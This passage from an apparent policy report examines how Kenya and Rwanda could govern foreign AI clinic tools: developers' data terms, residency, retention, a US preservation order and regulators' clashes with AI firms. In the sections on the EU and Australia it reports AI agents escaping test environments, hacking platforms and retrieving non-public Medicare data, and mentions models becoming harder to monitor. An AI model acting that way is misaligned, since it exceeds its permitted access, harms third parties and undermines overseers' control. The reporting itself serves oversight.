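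The addendum's transfer provisions have a similar gap. For data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, they rely mainly on *standard contractual clauses*, fixed terms that regulators there accept as protection for data sent abroad. The addendum has no equivalent for Kenya or Rwanda, so a clinic in either country would have to persuade its own data protection office that OpenAI's general promises about security and confidentiality are enough, or negotiate better terms.

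Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, customers may not send "Protected Health Information" without signing a separate healthcare addendum. That term comes from American health privacy law, which does not normally apply to clinics in Nairobi. A Kenyan clinic might therefore be free to send patient notes without the addendum, which a hospital in Boston could not do, but it should probably ask for the addendum's extra protection anyway.

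OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that the company's services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition" and make customers responsible for following medical law. These terms override the main agreement where the two conflict. The partners in Horizon 1000 may have signed special terms, but if they have not, a clinic that followed the programme's purpose would be using the service for something OpenAI says it is not intended for.

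### Where the computers are

Developers sell two guarantees about location that customers easily confuse. *Data residency* means the developer keeps stored data in a chosen region. *Inference residency* means the model also runs there. A clinic with only data residency could have its logs stored in Japan while the model processes every note elsewhere.

According to OpenAI's *Your data*, a guide for customers who connect their own software to its models, the company offers data storage in ten regions: the United States, Europe, Australia, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. It runs models within the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and the Emirates, where the choice of models is small. It offers no African region for storing data or running models. Customers need approval for any region outside the United States, and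 pay 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. If a customer doesn't choose a region, OpenAI makes no promise about where it processes their data.

Inference residency does not ensure that all processing stays in the chosen country. For organisations that use ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* explains that the guarantee covers only the specialised chips that run the model. Other computers may still extract text from an uploaded document, or route the request, in another country.

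A Kenyan clinic buying directly from OpenAI could pay to keep its notes in Europe, but not in Kenya. A data protection office might find Europe easier to accept because European law is strict. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, which has data centres in South Africa. The clinic would have to check whether the model it wants runs there or whether its notes would only be stored there. South Africa is still a foreign country under Kenyan and Rwandan law.

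### What the developer keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, and these may contain the notes and the replies. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. A Rwandan clinic without it would have up to 30 days of patient records stored abroad, and would presumably need the data protection office's certificate.

How long OpenAI keeps data also depends on which of its interfaces a programmer chooses. Chat Completions ordinarily keeps nothing beyond the 30-day logs, while Conversations stores the exchange until someone deletes it and cannot be used with Zero Data Retention. Two clinics with identical contracts could therefore leave very different records with OpenAI, so an ethics committee or data protection office should ask which interface the tool uses.

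Zero Data Retention has exceptions too. The company can withdraw it for particular models, after written notice, to investigate a severe risk. It may then keep content that its software flags and have people read it. Its systems also scan images for child sexual abuse material and keep suspected matches for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. A clinic should know this before it sends photographs of children's skin conditions.

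Otherwise, few people at OpenAI should see a note. *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes access as limited to authorised personnel for listed purposes. An older trade report, Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, says the authorised personnel include outside contractors bound to confidentiality. A clinic can ask for an audit once a year, at its own expense and only where data protection law requires OpenAI to allow one. OpenAI may instead offer a summary of its existing audit reports, which is the realistic option for a chain of 16 clinics.

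### Training on patients' notes

For ordinary business use, developers' terms mostly address the common fear that they will train their next model on African patients' records. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since 1 March 2023, unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's commercial terms have also barred training on customers' content, but it has its own data retention periods and locations, which Rwanda's software teams would have to check separately.

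The customer who gives that agreement, though, is whoever holds the account. If a software vendor holds it for a group of clinics, the vendor could turn on data sharing without patients or clinicians knowing. The business terms also don't apply when a nurse pastes a note into a personal ChatGPT account, where OpenAI may use conversations for training unless the user opts out.

Developers can also obtain records through research, such as OpenAI's joint study with Penda. The research agreement and the ethics approval govern that use, and the promises attached to the developer's API do not cover it. To find out what a developer may do with such records, a patients' group would have to see the agreement between the research partners.

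The customer owns the reply that comes back to the clinic. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 gave customers ownership of all output, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) quotes the same wording from August 2026. But the 2025 version also prohibited customers, with some exceptions, from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. If Rwanda's health ministry collected three years of advice, had clinicians correct it, and wanted to train a small Kinyarwanda model on the result, it would own the text but might still need OpenAI's permission, depending on whether a triage model for health centres counts as a competitor.

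### When a foreign court stops deletion

OpenAI's promises to delete data have an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and had argued that deleted conversations might have contained evidence of copying.

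OpenAI objected that the order to keep logs broke its privacy commitments to users, but a district judge upheld it. The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and business customers of the API, except those with Zero Data Retention. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Penda's randomised trial ran from April to July 2025, so if the chain was using OpenAI's standard settings, the order would have covered the advice its clinicians received.

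If a patient in Nairobi had exercised their right to deletion under Kenyan law during those months, OpenAI would have had to refuse the clinic's request to delete the data, even though neither the clinic nor the patient had any part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's contract excuses it in this situation, but Kenyan law does not expressly excuse the clinic.

Courts in many countries, including Kenya, can issue orders like this one to preserve evidence, and the publishers had a real interest in logs that might prove their case. OpenAI also had to keep the data separate and could not use it for other purposes. The order matters to a host regulator because it shows that a 30-day limit in a contract is a default, which a judge in another country can suspend for reasons unrelated to health care. Zero Data Retention would have avoided the problem because there would have been no logs to preserve.

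### Three things Horizon 1000 has not settled in public

ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, could not tell from Horizon 1000's launch material where inference runs, who owns locally adapted models, or who pays after the pilot. OpenAI's general terms partly answer each question.

According to ICTworks, symptoms typed in Kayonza, a district in eastern Rwanda, might go to Virginia. If the programme connects directly to OpenAI's standard service, the data must leave Africa, because OpenAI has no data region there. If the partners use an open model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, the data could stay in Kigali. OpenAI has released some open models. The partners could clear this up by saying which setup they use.

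The ownership question concerns weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Suppose Rwanda fine-tunes an OpenAI model on notes from its health centres. OpenAI tells business customers that custom models are "yours alone to use", so no other customer would get Rwanda's version. But according to an older Maginative report, OpenAI retains ownership of fine-tuned models, and the 2025 agreement gave customers no ownership of any part of the service. Rwanda could probably not move the weights to its own servers, so its adapted model would depend on OpenAI continuing to run it.

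Fine-tuning also weakens privacy. OpenAI's fine-tuning service and hosted evaluation tool do not qualify for Zero Data Retention, and both store data until the customer deletes it. A ministry that uploaded thousands of Kinyarwanda notes to fine-tune or test the model would therefore leave more patient data abroad than one that used the model without doing either.

Penda avoided most of this because its adaptations are written instructions, which it can give to another company's model. Rwanda could also use written instructions and keep its test cases in the country. But Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, has said that AI in the country's health systems must be trained on local data, and instructions alone would not meet that requirement. To train a model and own the result, Rwanda would do better with an open model.

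The budget is roughly $16,700 per clinic per year over three years, which has to cover tools, training and support as well as the use of the model. Penda's figures of more than 8,000 calls a day across 16 clinics come to about 500 per clinic. At an assumed price of one cent per call, a clinic would spend about $1,800 a year on the model, and 1,000 clinics would spend about $1.8 million. A ministry could perhaps afford that. Support staff, devices and internet connections would probably cost far more, and ICTworks reports that Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, a large financier of health programmes, regards unreliable internet and electricity as significant barriers.

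Carl Mabuka, a technology executive writing for The New Times, proposes a test in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). He asks whether a Rwandan official can take back control without phoning California when the programme reaches its thousandth clinic. He also asks where the logs are and which Rwandan office gets the call when something goes wrong. The government could tell its clinics to stop using a tool, but getting the logs back would depend on who had signed the contract, because OpenAI returns or deletes data on its customer's instructions. To pass this test, the ministry should hold the account itself or have a written right to direct whoever does.

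### Sharing conditions against rules that keep data at home

Funders want data for more than audits. Those that pay for a study usually want other researchers to be able to check it, and those that pay for disease control want to see case numbers. Where the law requires health records to stay in the country, the EVAH funders mostly accept the restriction. Governments that pay for health care in other countries can push harder for data because they have more to offer.

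Kenya and the United States signed a health agreement on 4 December 2025. The United States committed $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million, according to Swissinfo's *Un tribunal de Kenia levanta el bloqueo sobre un acuerdo de salud* (2026). The agreement came with a data-sharing agreement. An early draft would have given American agencies access to Kenya's national health database under US federal law, ICTworks reports, but after protests the parties changed the text so that Kenyan law prevails.

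The Consumer Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah went to court, arguing that the public had too little say in the agreement and that it would give the United States real-time access to Kenyan health records. That December the High Court barred the government from implementing the agreement to the extent that it allowed the transfer of medical, epidemiological or sensitive personal health data.

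The Court of Appeal lifted that order, holding that the public interest favoured continuing the programme during the appeal because suspending it would harm treatment for 1.4 million Kenyans. The judges did not decide whether the agreement is constitutional. Kenyan Digest's *Court of Appeal Lifts Block on KSh328 Billion Kenya-US Health Deal* (2026) dates the ruling to 9 October 2026 and its publication to 13 October, while Swissinfo reports that the judges ruled in May and published the full text in October. The court had scheduled the appeal for 30 October, but on 25 November The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) described the case as ongoing.

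In that article the American envoy, Carla Benini, says the data is anonymised. If so, the petitioners have little or no reason to fear access to individual records. But deleting names is not enough to anonymise data. A record of a 61-year-old woman who began HIV treatment in a small sub-county in March may describe only one person. The public would learn more from the text of the data agreement and an example of the files Kenya sends than from either side's description.

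The agreement involves governments, not an AI developer, but the court's reasoning also matters for AI programmes. When a single agreement funds medicines and also provides for data transfers, a judge who suspends the transfers risks stopping the medicines. Funders could avoid this by putting the data terms in a separate agreement, which a court could suspend without affecting the medicines. On a smaller scale, suspending a data transfer could cut a clinic off from a foreign AI tool it depends on.

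#### The African Union's framework

Africa CDC, the public health agency of the African Union (AU), announced in *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) that the union's member states had validated the framework on 22 October 2026. The framework would set common safeguards and guide countries in writing their own laws. Its main proposal is a federated approach, which would let countries share information across borders while each keeps oversight of its own national systems.

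Africa CDC's announcement does not give the technical design, but federated systems generally run the analysis where the data is stored and share only the results. Suppose researchers want to know how often children with malaria return to a clinic within a week. Kenya and Rwanda each run the same program on their own records. Kenya reports 200 returns among 4,000 children and Rwanda 90 among 3,000, so the researchers can calculate a combined rate of 4.1% (290 of 7,000) without any child's record crossing a border. For this to work, both countries must record visits in the same way. They must also withhold very small counts, because a report of one case in a district could identify the patient.

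An auditor or a research funder could use this approach to check results without collecting the records. It would not help with the notes that a clinic tool sends to a foreign model, because the model has to receive a note to comment on it. The note stays in the country only if the model runs there.

The framework has not been adopted. Africa CDC must write in the amendments that member states agreed, then take it through the AU's policy processes. Africa CDC expects the AU to consider it in 2027. Each country must then implement it, with technical help from Africa CDC and Transform Health, a coalition of organisations working on digital health. This could take years. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, on which the framework builds, was adopted in 2014 but came into force only in 2023. Until governments change their laws, a clinic in Kigali or Nairobi must follow the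 current ones.

### Is the data better off at home?

Francisca Mutapi, a professor of global health at the University of Edinburgh, argues in Semafor that African countries risk supplying raw data while others capture its value. She wants them to "domesticate" AI in health, which means storing and processing the data in African systems and having regulators able to validate tools for African patients. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and by the estimates she cites, companies handle 70% to 90% of its cloud traffic elsewhere. In her view, whoever stores and processes data is often best placed to build the models, and countries that rely on foreign infrastructure also come to rely on foreign law.

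Her point about law is strong. The American preservation order did what she warns of, and no Kenyan court could have lifted it. Her point about value is weaker for ordinary clinic tools, because developers' business terms say they can't train on the notes, but it is stronger for fine-tuning and joint studies, where a foreign partner may learn a lot about how African clinics work and keep the improved product.

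Annie Hartley, who leads a global health technology laboratory, goes further, telling TechCabal (2026) that African institutions must control their data, models and governance even when a donor pays for the pilot. She thinks scarce money and computing power can be an advantage because they push researchers to learn from small, carefully chosen datasets. Local ownership would also remove the uncertainty over weights in Horizon 1000. But ownership alone would not make a tool accurate, and a locally owned model would need the same audits as Penda's.

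However, scientists need data from many countries to study rare diseases or to notice that a treatment is failing across a region. *Africa Has The Science. Now It Needs To Govern Its Health Data* (2026), an opinion article on africa.com, argues that fragmented national rules make cross-border research harder and leave doubts about how countries will share its benefits. It recommends closer cooperation, which is compatible with Mutapi's view. In August, the World Health Organization launched a data hub for 47 African countries that lets governments compare health trends while keeping control of national data (allAfrica, 2026). Such a hub works well for statistics but is much less useful to researchers who need individual records to find out why some patients did badly.

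Storing and processing data locally also costs money, and small clinics would pay the most per patient. Suppose a server that can run an open model costs $30,000 and lasts three years, and that power, repairs and part of a technician's salary add $15,000 a year, for a total of $25,000 a year. At the assumed cent per call, a foreign model costs one clinic about $1,800 a year, so the server would break even only if around 14 clinics shared it. These numbers are guesses, but in general a clinic pays a foreign developer only for the calls it makes, whereas it pays for its own server even when the server is idle. The open model may also give worse advice than the best commercial ones, which would harm patients.

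A local server is not necessarily safer. A thief can steal one from a clinic's back room, and a small organisation may go months without installing security updates. In July 2023 a cyberattack disrupted eCitizen, the Kenyan government's portal for public services. Large developers employ security teams, and OpenAI commissions independent audits of its controls. But large developers are not necessarily secure either. Mabuka points out that OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that some of its agents had entered American government websites and posted information from one of those sites elsewhere online. A regulator comparing the options would learn more from the particular data centre, its staff and its backups than from the country it is in.

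Kenya's regulations seem a reasonable compromise on storage. A working copy inside the country lets clinics keep treating patients if a foreign company cuts them off. People abroad could still read the notes, so Kenya also needs its rules on consent and safeguards. In Rwanda, the data protection office decides whether to allow storage abroad before it begins, which protects patients only if the office examines the developer's terms closely.

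ICTworks argues that better contracts are a cheaper form of control than national computing centres. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia turned down health data agreements linked to the United States without owning the computers to replace American ones. ICTworks suggests that twenty countries negotiating together could write data location, audit rights and exit terms into every AI agreement, and that a foundation could pay for a joint office to negotiate them. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, quoted by ICTworks, counters that coordination between governments is very costly, so each has a reason to make its own deal. Kenya and Rwanda could start smaller by agreeing on a single set of transfer clauses, as the European Union did, and refusing to let clinics sign with any developer that would not attach them.

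## What happens when a host regulator rejects the developer's rules?

Neither Kenya nor Rwanda appears to have blocked a frontier developer's model, so their regulators would have to look at other countries to see whether refusal works. Regulators that could cut off access to a chatbot got changes from its developer within weeks or months. Italy's fine against OpenAI took much longer and came to nothing. The European Union, which has by far the strongest legal powers, had only asked questions by early December 2026.

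### Blocking Grok and DeepSeek

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Governments objected to the sexualised images of women and minors that people were making with it. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended the service on 11 January and appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, but restored access after nearly two weeks (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after about three weeks.

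Both governments acted after X, Musk's social network, promised more safeguards. An Indonesian official said X had introduced "layered" measures that the government would keep checking, and the ministry kept the option of suspending access again. xAI also told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude pornographic content altogether, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. In response to wider criticism, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

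It is hard to tell how much the two blocks achieved, because regulators in Europe and elsewhere in Asia were condemning the images at the same time, and the EU opened an investigation in late January. The demand was also easy to meet, since xAI could restrict one feature that few people would defend and leave the rest of the product alone. To find out whether the safeguards work, the Indonesian ministry would have to test repeatedly whether Grok can be made to produce forbidden images, in Indonesian as well as English.

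South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission was gentler with DeepSeek, whose chatbot app launched there in January 2025. The commission announced an inquiry on 7 February and recommended that the company suspend the service, and DeepSeek agreed. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it.

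In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts to companies in China and the United States without consent (Lee and Yim, 2025, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*). Downloads resumed on 28 April, four days after the commission announced its findings and 72 days after the pause began. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and issued a Korean version, but had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The Asia Business Daily also reported that Nam Seok, a director general at the commission, had said the company could decide when to resume once it had carried out the recommendations.

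### Italy's ban and Italy's fine

Italy has used both an emergency ban and a fine against OpenAI, with opposite results. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban at the end of March, when OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

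The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users, ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, and ordered the company to run a public awareness campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

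The court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law, as Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company with a main establishment in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority. This arrangement, known as the *one-stop shop*, keeps companies from facing 27 separate investigations of the same conduct. According to Rijo, in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the Garante lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, the year after the breach.

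When OpenAI opened an office in Ireland, the EU's shared data rules moved power over the company from Italy's regulator to Ireland's. Kenya and Rwanda have no such arrangement, so an OpenAI subsidiary in Nairobi would presumably make Kenyan enforcement easier by giving the regulator local staff to question and assets to seize. But if the African Union ever builds a similar arrangement into its data rules, the country where developers choose to register would gain much of the power over them.

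### What the European Union can do, and what it has done

The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give the Commission technical access to their models and how the Commission conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

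The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more reliable because his firm represents model providers before the office. Some requests covered security, independent testing, and how companies monitor a model once it is on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

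It is less clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the rules for AI systems, rather than the models inside them, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. A company that wants to keep selling in Europe would probably answer either kind of request, because the Commission can evaluate the model if the reply is unsatisfactory.

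#### Questions about escaped agents

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the companies answered the August requests, but the AI Office sent both of them further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

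Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report therefore informs regulators only of incidents that the companies' own monitoring detects.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies to its requests.

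Formal proceedings would have to settle whether the AI Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing, so the companies could argue that a model under test is not yet on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies must manage the risks of other models they sell in Europe, but it is uncertain whether that brings an unreleased model within the law.

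Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further, up to removing models from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Removal would be severe for European hospitals and firms already using the model, and Bloomberg notes that the proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of targeting American companies.

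### OpenAI's late email to Australia

Australia objected to OpenAI's view of when to tell a government that something had gone wrong, rather than to a written rule. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The dates below come mostly from emails and messages tabled in parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

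| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
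| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw in its portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of it | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 109 |

OpenAI told the government about the breach 29 days after recording it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That reason has some merit, because the company was reviewing billions of agent runs, and a stream of half-checked warnings would have taken up the time of security staff around the world.

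But the agent had found a way to make the portal run instructions without a password, and Services Australia had no reason to look for a breach during those 29 days. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

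The government was slow too. OpenAI's message sat for almost a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI was partly responsible for the delay, because it wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend the hearing and sent Kwon. Australia still obtained a promise of immediate notice in future and a review of agents' test runs going back to November 2025. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. It is also examining whether the breach was illegal. Without waiting for a law, a health ministry could use its agreement with a developer to set a reporting deadline in hours, define which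 incidents must be reported, and name an office that answers at night.

### When the developer stays away

A developer can also respond to a country's rules by withholding its product. DeepSeek did this temporarily in South Korea, by agreement with the regulator. Meta went further with Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025 for others to download and build on. The models' terms did not allow individuals living in the EU, or companies with their main place of business there, to use them. When Meta held back similar models in 2024, it blamed unpredictable regulation in Europe.

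Meta restricted Llama 4 in the EU, so even a large, rich market cannot be sure that a developer will accept its terms. The restriction fell mainly on European builders, because Europeans could still use finished products built elsewhere with Llama 4. An American company could therefore sell Europeans a tool that a company in Lyon was not allowed to make. If a developer imposed the same terms in Kenya, Penda might lose access because it writes its own instructions for the model, while a foreign vendor of clinic software might be unaffected.

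A small market has less bargaining power. At the assumed price of one cent per call, a chain of Penda's size would pay OpenAI roughly $29,000 a year. A developer might spend more than that on lawyers before answering any questions about its training data. The prestige of a partnership with the Gates Foundation or a government probably protects Kenya and Rwanda more than the fees they generate.

Regulators sometimes want a company to stay out of their market. Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

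### Enforcing through local deployers

In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, published on an Oxford law blog in December 2024, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue that small states can enforce their rules on local deployers. They expect many firms of modest size, because building a product on a frontier model resembles ordinary software development. They also argue that a state can punish a local firm without help from any other government, and that firms that obey the law will want their competitors to do the same and may take them to court. The regulator can also hire staff who understand a clinic tool without having to outbid a frontier developer for them.

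The argument depends on there being "sufficiently diverse and competitive deployer markets". The three do not claim that the method works on developers, and they say that regulating developers will remain "challenging".

None of the cases above tests the argument directly, because the regulators dealt with the developer or with whoever gave the public access to its product. The Korean pause worked through two app stores. The EU is now trying a similar route against "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. The AI Act has banned these apps since 2 December. That day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These companies are easier to find than hundreds of app makers, but a small state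 might struggle to make Apple comply.

Kenya's experience partly supports the argument. Its data protection office already fines local businesses, and the Pharmacy and Poisons Board has undisputed authority over a Nairobi clinic chain. Yet the Board decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the tool went unregulated even though there was a local company to regulate.

Enforcement against a clinic is also limited even when the regulator is willing to act. If a tool often mistranslates doses into Kinyarwanda, the regulator can order the clinic to switch off the translation, add a nurse's check, or use another model, but it cannot make the clinic repair a model the clinic does not own. Local enforcement therefore helps with many deployment risks, but it does much less about risks from the model itself and nothing about an agent that a developer is testing in California.

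Competition among deployers may also be missing. In Rwanda, Horizon 1000 brings tools into clinics through a single government-supported programme, so no rival clinic chain has a reason to report a breach. Hacker and colleagues expect deployers to press for rules on developers so that they can share liability. Clinics might well want that, but a chain of 16 clinics has little chance of changing OpenAI's standard terms on its own.

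Hacker and colleagues recommend cooperation to influence developers, which would work through international technical standards. Standards bodies usually give each country's national body one vote, so Rwanda's vote counts as much as America's. The vote is useful only if a country can pay engineers to attend meetings and read drafts, though several countries could share a team.

### Why some refusals worked

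| Case | Power the authority used | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Emergency ban | New privacy controls after about four weeks |
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2024 | €15 million fine | A court annulled it in 2026 |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Recommendation to suspend, carried out through app stores | New privacy policy after 72 days; the company accepted part of the recommendations |
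| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Block | Promised safeguards after nearly two weeks |
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Block | Promised safeguards after about three weeks |
| Australia and OpenAI, 2026 | Parliamentary inquiry and task force | Apology and a promise of immediate notice |
| EU, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Requests for information | Replies, which the Commission is assessing |

A regulator's power to block a service explains how quickly these cases were resolved better than market size does. xAI satisfied Malaysia before Indonesia, although Malaysia has about 35 million people and Indonesia about 280 million. In every quick case, though, the developer could comply by changing a setting, a notice or a policy, and nobody asked for anything as expensive as a data centre. Market size probably matters more for demands of that kind, which may be why OpenAI offers data storage in Europe but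 not in Africa.

Whether a developer has a local company matters mostly for fines. Malaysia could block Grok without xAI having an office in Kuala Lumpur, but a regulator can force payment only from a company that its courts can reach. The EU's large market partly makes up for the lack of a local company, since a provider that refused to pay would put its European sales at risk.

Australia is the exception, because it won promises from OpenAI without blocking or fining anyone. OpenAI had admitted the breach and needed to repair its reputation in a country whose government wanted American AI investment. Kenya or Rwanda might get a similar apology, but a hearing in Nairobi would probably attract less of the foreign press coverage that made the Sydney hearing uncomfortable for OpenAI.

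Regulators may also find it harder to block a clinic tool than a chatbot. When Malaysia blocked Grok, its users could switch to a competitor immediately. If Kenya blocked the model behind AI Consult, clinicians would lose their warnings until Penda had connected and tested another model, and some patients might be worse off in the meantime. The Kenyan Court of Appeal faced a similar choice when it let the health agreement with the United States continue in order to protect patients' treatment. A regulator can make its threat of a block more credible by requiring every clinic tool to have a second model, already tested in shadow mode, that can take over if the first becomes unavailable.

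## Does weak local capacity justify rules set from outside?

A backup model in shadow mode is useful only if someone can judge its advice, and a small regulator may have nobody to spare for the job. The developer employs far more specialists and has already tested the model. Someone in favour of fast deployment could therefore argue:

1. Patients in countries such as Rwanda lack good care today, and AI tools could improve it.
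2. Local review is slow, or lacks the expertise to judge AI, so patients suffer while they wait for it.
3. The developer can test its product better than any local body can.
4. The developer's rules should therefore suffice until local bodies catch up.

Bill Gates argues for urgency in *Expanding access to health care through AI* (2026). He says Sub-Saharan Africa is short nearly 6 million health workers, a gap that even the most aggressive hiring and training cannot close in the foreseeable future. He also cites a World Health Organization estimate that low-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries, not counting people who never reach a clinic.

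In a speech at the University of Global Health Equity in Butaro, Rwanda, on 22 July 2026, he also said that profit, customers' ability to pay and the location of data centres would normally keep AI in rich countries, which would be "a great injustice", AllAfrica reported. He argued that Africa should have the tools from the early stages because its health workers are the most overloaded. Poorer countries have often waited many years for medicines and vaccines that rich countries already used, which supports his argument.

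Gates expects local institutions, including the university, to adapt the tools to African languages and illnesses, and he did not say that a developer's rules should replace Rwanda's. But if he is right about the urgency, a six-month review appears to mean six months of avoidable deaths, and a temporary exemption seems a small request.

### What does a six-month delay cost?

The number of deaths from poor care does not show how many a clinic tool could prevent, because a correct warning achieves little if the clinic has no oxygen or has run out of the drug the patient needs. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that Horizon 1000 follows cuts of billions of dollars in Western aid, and that nobody has tested whether AI tools can make up for them.

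The Penda trial can be used to estimate roughly how uncertain the harm from delay is. In a chain with 400,000 visits a year, as Penda has, a six-month delay affects 200,000 visits. Suppose about 2% of visits end in treatment failure without the tool. If the trial's main estimate is right, the delay leads to about 900 extra failures. The trial's confidence interval runs from about 1,800 extra failures to about 300 fewer, in which case the tool would have made care slightly worse. Most of these failures are unresolved symptoms or unplanned visits, and few are deaths.

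Review also has a benefit, because it can stop a bad tool. It is worth the delay when:

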